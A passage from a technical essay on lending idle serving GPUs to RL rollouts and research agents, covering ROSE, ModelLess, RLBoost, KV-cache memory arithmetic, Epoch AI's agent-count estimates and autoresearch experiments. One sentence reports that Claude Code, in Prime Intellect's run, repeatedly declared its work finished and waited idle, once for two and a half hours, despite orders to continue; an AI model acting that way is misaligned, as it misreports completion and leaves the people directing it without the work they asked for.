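This would make transfers up to 6.7 times as fast. The measured transfer time for the 32B model fell from 584 seconds to 89 on a link of one gigabit per second, a 6.6-fold speedup, and from 96 seconds to 21 at 200 gigabits per second. The faster link could in theory carry the entire model in under three seconds, so most of the remaining time must go to preparing, storing and unpacking the data. The list stops being worthwhile when more than roughly 20% of the weights have changed.

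The training machines send their updates to a relay, and each serving GPU fetches only the parts of the model it holds. This lets GPUs join or leave between steps. Because the transfers overlap with other work, they lengthen training by at most 5%.

The changes are exact, so the borrowed GPUs end up with the same weights as the trainer. But identical weights can still give slightly different results when run on different software. Gholipour and colleagues warn that the inference and training programs may assign different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the training step. An operator who serves customers at low precision would have to check that the research model's rollouts still match its trainer.

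### What ROSE gained

The experiments used two clusters of H800s joined by a 200-gigabit link. Qwen3-8B learned a simple grid game, using eight GPUs for training and eight for rollouts, and ROSE could borrow up to 16 serving GPUs. Qwen3-32B learned household tasks described in text, using 32 GPUs for training and 16 for rollouts, and ROSE could borrow up to 64. The serving GPUs ran older Qwen models of about the same sizes to answer requests from the Microsoft record.

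Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with two systems that had the same dedicated GPUs but could not borrow more: ROLL, the training framework on which they built ROSE, and AReaL, which generates rollouts continuously without waiting for training. They ran ROLL with two algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. GRPO uses a fixed number of tasks per step. DAPO keeps starting new tasks until enough of them have attempts with different scores, because the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores the same. DAPO can need up to 5.7 times the usual number of rollouts.

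| Compared with | Throughput with ROSE, Qwen3-8B | Throughput with ROSE, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| ROLL, using GRPO | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| ROLL, using DAPO | 1.42 times | 3.31 times |
| AReaL | 1.44 times | 2.69 times |

The models reached almost the same final scores with ROSE as without it. The throughput gains come from extra hardware, since ROSE had up to five times as many GPUs available for rollouts of the 32B model. With GRPO, throughput was only 1.46 times as high. All weight updates still ran on the 32 training GPUs, so borrowing more GPUs does not help once the rollouts keep pace with training.

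A smaller test comes closer to measuring fungibility. Starting from eight dedicated rollout GPUs, ROSE made rollouts 1.26 times as fast with four borrowed GPUs, 1.45 times with eight and 1.69 times with sixteen. If rollout speed were proportional to the number of GPUs, a borrowed GPU would have contributed 52%, 45% and 35% as much as a dedicated one. The real figures are probably higher, because a few very long rollouts limit the gain from any additional GPU, dedicated or not. The borrowed GPUs were also serving customers during the test.

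Gao and colleagues report that ROSE never broke the service-level objective. The 99th-percentile interval between tokens was 136 milliseconds in the 8B test, against a limit of 150, and 398 in the 32B test, against a limit of 450. These limits are lenient. A token every 150 milliseconds is fewer than seven per second, and one every 450 is just over two, while DeepSeek's customers received about 21 per second on average. Gao and colleagues mention 50 milliseconds as an example of a limit for serving. Their 7B serving model had a 99th-percentile interval of 118 milliseconds under ServerlessLLM even without rollouts, so the test provides little evidence about services with much tighter limits.

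More user traffic also leaves less GPU capacity for rollouts. Doubling the number of requests in the 8B test made rollouts take 15% longer and raised the interval to 150.1 milliseconds, slightly over the limit.

### How much serving capacity is idle

The case for ROSE depends on idle capacity on serving GPUs. Gao and colleagues report average utilization of 18.9% for compute and 14.3% for memory, which they measured by replaying a day of recorded requests on eight H800s running Qwen3-8B, not on a working fleet. The requests came from a different source than the Microsoft record used in the main tests. The utilization figures depend heavily on the number of GPUs relative to the number of requests, which the experimenters chose. Serving the same traffic on four GPUs would have roughly doubled compute utilization.

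The model is also small enough to leave plenty of space for a second one. Its weights take about 16 gigabytes, a fifth of an H800's memory, while V3 takes more memory than an eight-GPU server has.

The traffic pattern alone would not leave GPUs four-fifths idle. In the Microsoft record, average traffic was 59% of traffic in the busiest minute. A fleet sized for that minute would be about 40% idle on average, and one with extra GPUs for bursts lasting seconds would be idle more. An operator who moves GPUs to other work as demand falls, as DeepSeek does, already uses part of this idle capacity.

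*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a week of traffic to little-used models running on 1,100 Nvidia H20 GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It calculates that the company could lend out 38% of the GPU time if it lent a model's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request and could restore the model in five seconds. The paper calls this an upper bound because it assumes unlimited demand for borrowed GPUs and ignores how the free ones are distributed among servers.

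Their sample favours lightly used models, because a model was included only if it averaged no more than one request every 20 seconds on a chosen day, although about half were busier than that in the week studied. Another 3,000 or so GPUs held models with no inference traffic. A frontier company's most popular model has a very different load, so neither 18.9% nor 38% is a good estimate for the GPUs that serve it.

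Ant Group's estimate also depends on how long customers may wait. If no more than 1% of a model's requests could be delayed, the lendable share would fall to 15%, even with the best waiting period for each model. Under the looser standard, which limits only typical waits and timeouts, the share would be about 8% if restoring a model took four minutes, which is close to the time a large model needs for a full restart.

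### ModelLess: lending the whole GPU

Shi and colleagues object to keeping a second model on the GPU because its weights take up memory used for customers' conversations. Their example is GLM-5.2, an open model that takes 373 gigabytes even with most weights stored at four bits. Spread over eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes each, it would use 47 gigabytes, or a third of the memory, on each GPU. The customers' model could then handle only fewer conversations at once or shorter ones.

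ROSE's experiments largely avoided this problem because Qwen3-32B, split over four GPUs, takes about 16 gigabytes on each. The problem is worst for large models on few GPUs. Split over a 72-GPU rack, the same 373 gigabytes would take only about 5 gigabytes per GPU, so a fleet of such racks might have room for two large models. Nobody has shown that ROSE's scheduling works at that scale, where a delay on one GPU can hold up all the others.

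ModelLess keeps only one model active on a group of GPUs. After a set time without requests, it puts the customers' model to sleep. It releases the model's GPU memory but keeps a copy of the weights in the server's main memory, so another model can use the GPUs in full. The program keeps running, which avoids most of the startup work. For GLM-5.2 on eight H20s, going to sleep took about one second and waking took 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a full restart.

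If a customer's request arrives while the borrowing model is running a batch job, ModelLess can save each unfinished request's KV cache to main memory and continue later from the same point. In a four-hour test, this produced 22% more output per unit of borrowed GPU time than aborting requests and restarting them, after a correction for crashes in the second run.

Rollouts are less suited to a long pause because the trainer is waiting for them. ModelLess would move them to another group of GPUs and recompute the cache there, much as ROSE does. ModelLess has code for this, but Shi and colleagues have not tested it with a reinforcement-learning run.

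The handover makes some customers wait longer for a response. The test replayed only 336 customer requests in just under four hours. The first token arrived within 176 milliseconds for half of them, but took more than two seconds for about 12%. The 99th percentile was 10.1 seconds, compared with about a third of a second in ROSE's test with small models. Delays of ten seconds might be acceptable for a little-used model but probably not for a popular chatbot.

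ModelLess also needs a lot of main memory. The saved weights and caches took up about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes, three times the total memory of a server in DeepSeek's older Fire-Flyer 2 cluster.

### RLBoost: GPUs that can disappear

Cloud companies rent out spare GPUs cheaply on condition that they can take them back at any time. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these preemptible GPUs for rollouts and a fixed group of GPUs for training. For a research job, the preemptible GPUs resemble serving GPUs that customers may need again, except that RLBoost has sole use of each one until the cloud company takes it back.

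RLBoost collects each token as soon as a GPU generates it. If the GPU becomes unavailable, another continues from the tokens already collected. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing half of the rollout machines 200 seconds into a step. Continuing the interrupted answers added 76% less time to the step than restarting them. When new machines become available, they fetch the latest weights without waiting for the next step. The training GPUs also generate rollouts at the start of each step, and do so for longer when few preemptible machines are available.

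With Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, RLBoost reached 1.51 to 1.97 times the throughput of the fixed training GPUs alone and trained on 28 to 49% more tokens per dollar. To make the experiments reproducible, Wu and colleagues used reliable machines and added or removed them according to a record of real cloud availability.

Each extra machine had only two H100s and a 50-gigabit network connection. In a test with the 14B model and a steady supply, adding six of these machines to an eight-GPU training server raised throughput to about 2.2 times its original level. If the whole gain is credited to the added hardware, each of the twelve extra GPUs contributed about 83% as much as each of the original eight. Part of the gain came from overlapping rollouts with training, so this figure doesn't measure the hardware alone. The result is still good evidence that rollouts don't need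 large servers or a fast network between them.

Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with their own enhanced version of RLBoost. ROSE completed rollouts 1.20 times as fast for the 8B model and 1.26 times as fast for the 32B model. RLBoost spent about 7% of its GPU time recovering from preemptions, while ROSE spent less than 1%. But the researchers chose a two-hour period in which the supply of preemptible GPUs was especially unstable, and for the 32B model ROSE could borrow 64 GPUs while RLBoost had at most 32. The 8B comparison is fairer because each system could use at most 16.

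### Keeping customer data away from research jobs

ROSE's controls protect customers from slow answers, but its experiments did not test data protection, which is a separate problem. A GPU that serves customers holds their conversations as tokens and in the KV cache, from which someone with access might be able to recover the text. A research job sharing the GPU must not be able to read the tokens or the cache.

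Shared memory pages are the most direct risk. When ROSE moves a page from the customers' cache to the rollout cache, the page has to be erased first, because the software that manages the shared pool may otherwise pass on the old data with it. Overwriting 16 gigabytes, a fifth of an H800's memory, takes about five milliseconds at the GPU's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The operator also needs separate processes and access rights for the two models, so that a fault or malicious code in one cannot reach the other's pages.

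Lending the entire GPU simplifies the separation but does not complete it. The system must erase the GPU's memory at each handover, and ModelLess may still hold saved caches in main memory while another model runs. Copies on disk, request logs and crash reports need the same protection. If the research and customer models have identical weights and share cached text, a rollout that starts unusually fast could reveal that a customer had sent the same text.

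Research agents also run programs, some of which they write themselves. ROSE runs these in containers on a separate cluster without GPUs, and the serving machines exchange only text with the containers. An operator would want to keep that arrangement and block any other connection from them to the serving network.

The research model also needs protection, because its weights, which may be unreleased, sit on machines that handle requests from the public. The channel that delivers new weights needs authentication and should be able to write only to the research model's memory. Otherwise, anyone who controlled the training cluster could change the model that customers use.

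## How many research agents a serving fleet can run: Epoch AI's estimate

ROSE and ModelLess use the capacity that customers leave idle. A company that stopped serving customers could give its entire fleet to research agents, whose own reasoning requires only inference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's new AI hardware could run. Epoch AI's overview page, *The finances of AI*, gives the estimate as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models at once, on memory shipped through 2027.

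Li and Bye define an agent as a single session that runs without a break, using the kind of model that powers programming agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Such a session works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week. The agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the agents' work varies.

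The calculation has two factors:

number of agents = GB300-equivalent GPUs × agents per GPU.

The GB300 is a recent Nvidia GPU, sold in racks of 72. Li and Bye start from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because its supply limits how many accelerators manufacturers can make. They take projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many GB300s that memory could equip. Building data centres may take longer than making the chips, so some of the hardware could come into use later.

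Even the amount of memory already shipped is uncertain. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, but Epoch AI only had sales figures for the two combined, so it had to estimate the mix.

The number of agents each GPU can support is probably the harder factor to estimate. For an open model, anyone can measure it by running the model. Using benchmarks of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as they estimate for frontier models. Outsiders cannot measure closed models this way, which is presumably why Epoch AI also used the cost of an hour of an agent's work. An agent that costs more to run probably uses more hardware, though prices also include a profit margin of unknown size.

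Li and Bye also calculate that, if a fifth of the hardware earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, while for the number of agents it is five times the bottom. This may be because the main unknown is how many tokens an agent uses per hour. An agent that uses more tokens takes up more hardware but also brings in more money.

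### The memory behind a long context

A rough count of agents per GPU is possible from first principles. It depends mostly on the KV cache. In the usual design, each layer of the model has several attention heads, which compare the new token with earlier ones in different ways. Each head that has its own keys and values stores one key and one value for every token, and each of these is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. The cache therefore grows with every token by

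2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 328 kilobytes per token.

The model has 64 attention heads per layer, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, each token would take 2.6 megabytes of memory.

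DeepSeek-V3 compresses further. For each token and layer it stores one list of 512 numbers, from which it can derive the keys and values of all its heads, plus 64 numbers that carry information about the token's position. Over 61 layers this makes

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or 70 kilobytes per token.

Zhao and colleagues published both totals in their account of V3. An agent that has been working on a codebase for a while could plausibly have a context of 100,000 tokens. That context takes 7 gigabytes of memory in V3 and 33 in Qwen-2.5 72B, although V3 has nine times as many weights.

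### One server

Eight H200s with 141 gigabytes each hold 1,128 gigabytes. V3's weights take 671 at eight bits, which leaves 457 gigabytes for caches:

(1,128 − 671) / 7.03 = 65 contexts of 100,000 tokens.

| Model and formats | Weights (GB) | Left for caches (GB) | Contexts of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, eight-bit weights | 671 | 457 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3, four-bit weights | 336 | 792 | 113 |
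| DeepSeek-V3, four-bit weights and eight-bit cache | 336 | 792 | 225 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, eight-bit weights | 73 | 1,055 | 32 |

Storing the weights in four bits makes room for 48 more agents on the same server, if the model stays accurate enough. After that, storing the caches in fewer bits has a larger effect, because they now fill most of the memory.

These figures leave out overhead. If the serving software uses a tenth of the memory for intermediate results and other purposes, the number of contexts falls from 65 to 49, or from 113 to 97.

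Memory bandwidth limits how fast these agents can work. With 65 agents generating text at once, the server must read nearly everything in its memory to produce one token for each agent. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them need about 29 milliseconds to read their combined 1,128 gigabytes. This limits each agent to about 34 tokens per second, or about 2,200 tokens per second for all 65.

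The arithmetic units would still be mostly idle. In V3, an average expert would receive two tokens per step, but it could process about 200 in the time it takes to read its weights. Running more agents would keep the units busier, but the server has no room for them.

### Why newer racks hold more agents

A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice as much as an H200, so a rack of 72 has 20,736 gigabytes. After storing one copy of V3's eight-bit weights, the rack has room for about 2,850 contexts, or 40 per GPU, compared with eight per H200 in the eight-GPU server. Sharing one copy of the weights among 72 GPUs instead of eight multiplies the number of contexts per GPU by about 2.3, and the larger memory of each GPU roughly doubles it again.

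Operators can get the gain from sharing on older hardware too. If 18 H200 servers share one copy of V3, as DeepSeek's decode groups do, each GPU has room for about 19 contexts. This sharing requires a fast network between the servers. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, treats the links between chips as the next bottleneck after memory bandwidth and capacity, and notes that large models spread over many chips are quickly approaching this limit.

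Comparing chips by arithmetic speed misses these effects. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. As the Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this measure, one GB300 can serve as many requests as eight H200s.

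In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the capacity of all AI chips to run agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Their peak eight-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold. The main reason capacity grew faster is Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Blackwell made up half of the computing power but 73% of the capacity for agents, according to iXBT's summary.

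The ratio of the agents that the world's chips could run to the training they could do therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8 in a year (4.6 / 2.6). A company that moves new serving hardware to research will gain more in agents than in training experiments.

The index is a calculated potential that doesn't account for software maturity. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a very large open model, the GB300's measured throughput was about half the calculated figure. Growth in agent capacity may slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total stock. On the index, Nvidia's next platform, the Vera Rubin VR200, scores only 2.2 times as high as a GB300.

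### How agents differ from chat users

A chat user typically asks one or two questions, while an agent may make hundreds of requests in the same conversation, each of which makes the context longer.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each. Repeating the prefill every time would mean processing about 5 million tokens:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000.

With a cache that survives between steps, the model processes only 100,000.

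Agents rely heavily on cached prompts. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. By August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens to humans' 1.4 trillion, and more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. The data cover only one platform, which guesses from usage patterns whether a customer is an agent. But a call-centre consultancy found something similar in its own Claude Code logs, where 96% of input was old conversation. Token counts therefore greatly overstate how much computation agents need, but not how much memory.

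Agents working on the same project can also share part of a cache if they start with the same instructions and description of the code. If the first 40,000 of 100,000 tokens are identical, the server can store that part once, and each agent needs only 4.2 gigabytes of its own instead of 7. The H200 server then has room for about 107 agents instead of 65. This works only for text at the beginning of the context, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it.

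Research agents also tolerate delay better than customers do. If the server had to give each user 100 tokens per second, it could read only 384 gigabytes between tokens, enough for about 16 agents with 100,000-token contexts. (With so few agents, each step uses only some of V3's experts, so the server doesn't have to read all the weights.) At 34 tokens per second, it could run 65 agents. That is four times as many, but total output rises only from about 1,600 tokens per second to 2,200. A lab with many independent ideas to test may prefer more agents, while one long line of reasoning would finish sooner at the higher speed.

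### Moving idle caches to cheaper memory

An agent generates no tokens while it waits for a test or a training experiment to finish, but its cache still takes up HBM. This hardly matters for a one-second pause, but if an agent works for five minutes and then waits 25 minutes for an experiment, its cache is idle for five sixths of the time.

The operator can move the cache to the server's main memory (DRAM) or to solid-state drives. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations make this necessary, and several open-source programs, including Mooncake Store and LMCache, can do it. In the example, the H200 server's 65 places could then support 390 agents if their pauses were evenly spread. The caches of the 325 waiting agents would take up about 2.3 terabytes. The servers that Ant Group used for ModelLess had 2 terabytes of main memory, so some of the caches would have to go to the drives.

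Reloading a 7-gigabyte cache is quick. Loading it from main memory takes about a tenth of a second over a single GPU's link, which carries up to 64 gigabytes per second. Loading it from DeepSeek's file system would take about a sixth of a second at the peak rate DeepSeek reports for one server. Recomputing the cache would occupy an entire server for about two seconds at the prefill speed LMSYS measured on H100s with short inputs, and for longer in practice, because attention over a long context takes more computation.

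Here a lab can run more agents by adding parts that are much cheaper than accelerators, but those parts aren't easy to get. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, one of the main memory manufacturers, expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

### What the agent benchmarks measured

Older benchmarks of serving hardware usually send independent requests of fixed length, so they miss most of these effects. Two benchmarks from 2026 replay recorded coding sessions instead. In one, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, increases the number of simultaneous agents until the system can no longer meet set targets for output speed and the wait for the first token. According to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test counts only periods in which all agents have been active for at least 30 seconds, and measures the accelerators' power draw at the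 same time. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt.

SemiAnalysis' benchmark, AgentX, uses recordings that programmers agreed to share, reduced to a form that protects their privacy. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, AgentX also examines whether the system finds repeated text in HBM, finds it in main memory or has to recompute it.

The definition of an agent greatly affects the count. Requests in AA-AgentPerf contain 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000, according to NVIDIA. An H200 server running V3 has room for about 240 contexts of 27,000 tokens, but only about 25 contexts of 262,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumes in its index. The median pause for tools in AA-AgentPerf is one second. Agents that wait for training experiments would leave far more room for others, so the benchmark probably understates how many such agents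 a system could support.

NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in AA-AgentPerf, using DeepSeek V4 Pro. In AgentX, it reports up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with the same model and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. These are a manufacturer's most favourable results. Memory probably explains much of the difference between 15 and 80. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at four bits and fit into one server of eight H200s. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across at least two servers, and the network between servers is slower than the links inside one.

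The number of agents a fleet can run also depends on how fast each agent needs to generate tokens. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when each user gets 160 tokens per second, while Epoch AI's index puts the gain per GPU at 2.2 times. The two measures differ, but a system that can barely reach a given speed can serve very few users at that speed, which makes any faster system look far better. SemiAnalysis compared chips running GLM-5.3, an open model with 744 billion weights. The B300, a close relative of the GB300, reached 19,984 tokens per second per chip at 93 tokens per second per user, and there is no H200 result at that speed. If research agents can work more slowly, an older fleet would be more useful for running them than such comparisons suggest.

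Dividing 19,984 by 93 gives 215 agents per chip, which is probably far too many. Throughput in agent benchmarks often includes input tokens, even those read from the cache. Artificial Analysis counts them, and most of the tokens in an AgentX request are cached input.

### Processors and storage for the agents' code

Agents also run programs, search files and call other software. Most of this work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and a fleet built for chatbots may have few to spare. AMD, which sells CPUs as well as GPUs, argues that agents are sharply increasing demand for CPUs, partly because agents start other agents to do parts of a task. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* claims that data centres now have four GPUs per CPU, down from eight, and may soon have about one. The current figure is hard to interpret because a typical server with eight H200s has two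 CPUs, which is already four GPUs per CPU.

If each agent's sandbox gets two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of main memory, the 65 agents on one H200 server would need 130 cores and 520 gigabytes. The server has roughly 100 cores, and some of those have to keep the GPUs supplied with work. With 390 agents, most of them waiting, the sandboxes would need up to 780 cores and about 3 terabytes of memory.

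These CPUs don't have to be near the GPUs, and ROSE kept them in a separate cluster. A lab could add ordinary servers or rent them from a cloud company, so CPUs are more an added cost than a technical limit. The exception is work that itself needs GPUs, such as training experiments.

Storage also grows with the number of agents. Each agent needs space for its own working copy of the code, its logs and results, and possibly model checkpoints. If each agent keeps 20 gigabytes, 30,000 agents need 600 terabytes. The agents can share one copy of the large datasets and of any files they don't change.

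### From one server to a fleet

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform. If all of them worked at once with 100,000-token contexts on a model like V3, they would fit on about 460 servers, or 3,700 H200s. Anthropic's own models may need much more hardware, but even at twenty times as much per agent, 74,000 H200s would be enough. OpenAI had inference hardware equivalent to about 850,000 H100s at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

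Li and Bye's estimate for the end of 2027 is similar. If a company had a tenth of the world's new hardware capacity and used half of its share for serving, its serving fleet would be 5% of the total. If it moved that whole fleet to research, it could run 1.7 to 8.6 million frontier agents, at least 55 times as many as Anthropic reported.

Use of agents is growing fast enough that labs might fill such a fleet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If the number of agents grew at that rate, 30,000 would become almost a million in five months.

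The agents would also need hardware for their experiments. If a company has as many GPUs for research as for serving, and each serving GPU runs eight agents, then every eight agents share one research GPU.

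## Autoresearch: training experiments on one to sixteen GPUs

Larger experiments need more GPUs, but a useful training experiment can be very small. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a program that lets an agent do research on language-model training overnight with a single GPU (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits the training script, trains a model for five minutes and checks the result. It keeps the edit if the model improved. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

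The script contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure, all of which the agent may change. A separate file, which the agent may not edit, measures the result in bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text it has not seen before, so lower is better. The model has only about 50 million parameters. One GPU runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

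Fortune (2026) reports that some critics saw little new in this. Researchers have long used automatic search to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the weights. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares nine search methods on Karpathy's task, each with 24 hours of GPU time. When the methods could change only a fixed list of settings, the older ones found better values than the language models. An agent that could edit the code came close, but the older methods reached a similar result about four times as fast. So for some experiments, a lab needs GPUs for training but hardly any agents.

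### Running many experiments at once

The developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on clusters, gave Karpathy's task to Claude Code with 16 GPUs instead of one. They report that in eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which produced valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 bits per byte to 0.974. About three quarters of that improvement came from the first 200 experiments. The next largest improvement came from doubling the model's width, after the agent had tried six widths simultaneously.

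The 16 GPUs completed about 90 experiments an hour, nine times the 10 that a single GPU completes when setup time is included. At full use they would have completed 160, so they were idle more than 40% of the time, presumably while the agent planned its next batch. A second agent could have used much of that time.

Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were H200s. A training step took 283 milliseconds on an H100 and 263 on an H200, so the H200's fungibility for this experiment was about 108%. Because every run lasted five minutes, the H200s also trained the model further. The same settings scored about 0.005 better on an H200, which is more than the agent gained from its last 490 experiments. Some settings also ranked differently on the two chips. A lower learning rate at the end of training sometimes scored better on the H100s but consistently scored worse on the H200s.

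The agent noticed the difference and began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s. A company whose serving fleet mixes chip generations would have the same problem. It could fix the number of training steps instead of the training time, or compare only runs on the same type of chip.

Modal, a cloud company, had Claude Code work on a different task, OpenAI's Parameter Golf, where the goal is to make the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. Modal reports 113 experiments in 15 hours, using 238 GPU-hours. That averages 16 GPUs, but the number in use varied from one to 40. The agent first tried about 40 settings on single GPUs. It later ran its five best candidates at full size, each on its own group of eight H100s, and these groups didn't have to exchange gradients. The score fell from 1.42 bits per byte to 1.12. SkyPilot and Modal both promote tools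 for this kind of work, so their accounts probably show it at its best.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger repetition on idle GPUs. Agents at this AI company did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200-hours. Their task was to train a model of 124 million parameters to a set quality in as few steps as possible. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. But the agents did not keep the GPUs busy by themselves, because Claude Code repeatedly said its work was finished and waited for instructions, once for two and a half hours, despite orders to continue.

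### The cost of agents and the cost of experiments

SkyPilot's run cost about $260 in GPU time, at roughly $2 an hour for an H100 and $2.30 for an H200. The calls to Claude, the agent that designed the experiments, cost an estimated $9, or about 3% of the total.

If prices roughly follow hardware use, research of this kind needs far more hardware for training than for inference. Eight agents working like SkyPilot's would have 128 GPUs for their experiments. In the earlier example of a company with as many research GPUs as serving GPUs, eight agents had to share one research GPU. If its serving GPUs can train models, such a company would do better to run fewer agents and convert most of those GPUs to training.

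The ratio is unlikely to be the same elsewhere. Dean's forecast for late 2027 gives experiments only about six times as much compute as research agents. Frontier-model agents may think for longer, start other agents and cost more per token. Prime Intellect's agents used 23.9 billion tokens, most of them probably cached, or about 2.4 million per training run. At SkyPilot's price for an H200, their GPU time would cost about $32,000. The agents would cost just as much if the average price per million tokens were $1.35:

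$32,200 / 23,900 = $1.35.

At 50 cents per million, they would cost about $12,000, or 27% of the total. Either way, the agents' share would be far above SkyPilot's 3%.

The size of the experiments also matters. A five-minute run on one H100 costs about 17 cents and a three-hour run on eight costs $48, but the agent may need the same amount of thought to design either one. An agent that reads papers, analyses old results or writes data-processing software may need no training GPUs.

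A more expensive agent can also save money on experiments. Modal's agent spent five and a half hours and more than 60 GPU-hours on runs that all hit their time limits because one step after training ran on a CPU. The agent repeatedly raised the limit before rewriting the step to run on a GPU. The next experiment finished in 52 minutes. At $2 per GPU-hour, the failed runs would cost more than $120, over ten times what SkyPilot paid for model calls.

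### Which models fit on serving GPUs

The models in these experiments are so small that memory hardly matters. For larger ones, a common rule is that training takes 16 bytes per parameter with the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, which means doing most of the arithmetic with sixteen-bit numbers while keeping a more precise copy of the weights. The 16 bytes consist of

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy of the weight) + 4 + 4 (two running averages).

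The 32-bit copy preserves corrections too small for the 16-bit format. Karpathy's nanochat, a compact program for training chat models, also stores most weights at 32 bits and converts them to 16 for the calculations. The 140 gigabytes mentioned earlier for a 13-billion-parameter model is only about 11 bytes per parameter, because that figure includes fewer of these copies.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 gigabytes of memory, and training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 gigabytes. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Serving the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes only 16 gigabytes for its weights.

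| Hardware | Memory (GB) | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter, before activations |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 | 5 billion parameters |
| One H200 | 141 | 8.8 billion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 | 40 billion |
| Server with eight H200s | 1,128 | 70.5 billion |
| Rack with 72 GB300s | 20,736 | 1.3 trillion |

The 8B model just fits on one H200, with 13 gigabytes left for activations. The 70B model would leave only one gigabyte on each of eight H200s, which is too little in practice.

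Activations are the easiest part to reduce. A GPU can process several small batches in turn and add up their gradients before it changes the weights. With nanochat, a single GPU produces nearly the same model as an eight-GPU server, but takes eight times as long.

Sharding spreads the other 16 bytes per parameter over several GPUs. Each GPU stores part of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and collects each layer's weights from the others when it needs them. On eight H100s, the 8B model takes 16 gigabytes per GPU. On two servers of H200s, the 70B model takes 70 gigabytes per GPU, half of each GPU's memory. Sharding doesn't reduce the total memory needed, and it adds communication. A typical scheme collects the sixteen-bit weights twice per step and distributes the gradients once, which moves about 6 bytes per parameter. For the 8B model on eight GPUs, each GPU receives about 42 gigabytes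 per step. That takes about a tenth of a second over an H100's NVLink and nearly a second over its network card, which runs at 50 gigabytes per second.

To reduce the number of parameters that the optimizer changes, a researcher can freeze the original weights and train adapters, which are small additional matrices, perhaps 1% of the model's size. For the 70B model, the frozen weights take 140 gigabytes and the adapters about 11, so two H200s are enough. If the frozen weights are in a four-bit format, as they often are on a serving machine, the total falls to about 46 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. Adapters are useful for fitting a finished model to a task, but not for pretraining or testing a new architecture, where there are no good weights to freeze.

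A smaller optimizer state helps with both kinds of experiment. Storing Adam's two running averages in eight bits each cuts the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 10. The 70B model then needs 700 gigabytes and fits on one server of eight H200s. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average instead of two for most weights and saves up to 4 bytes per parameter. But these changes can affect training, so the researcher must check that they don't distort the comparison.

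### How long training takes

A model can fit into memory and still take too long to train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists a run that did 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, or half their peak speed. At that rate, pretraining with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take

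| Model | Training tokens | Time at the speed of eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
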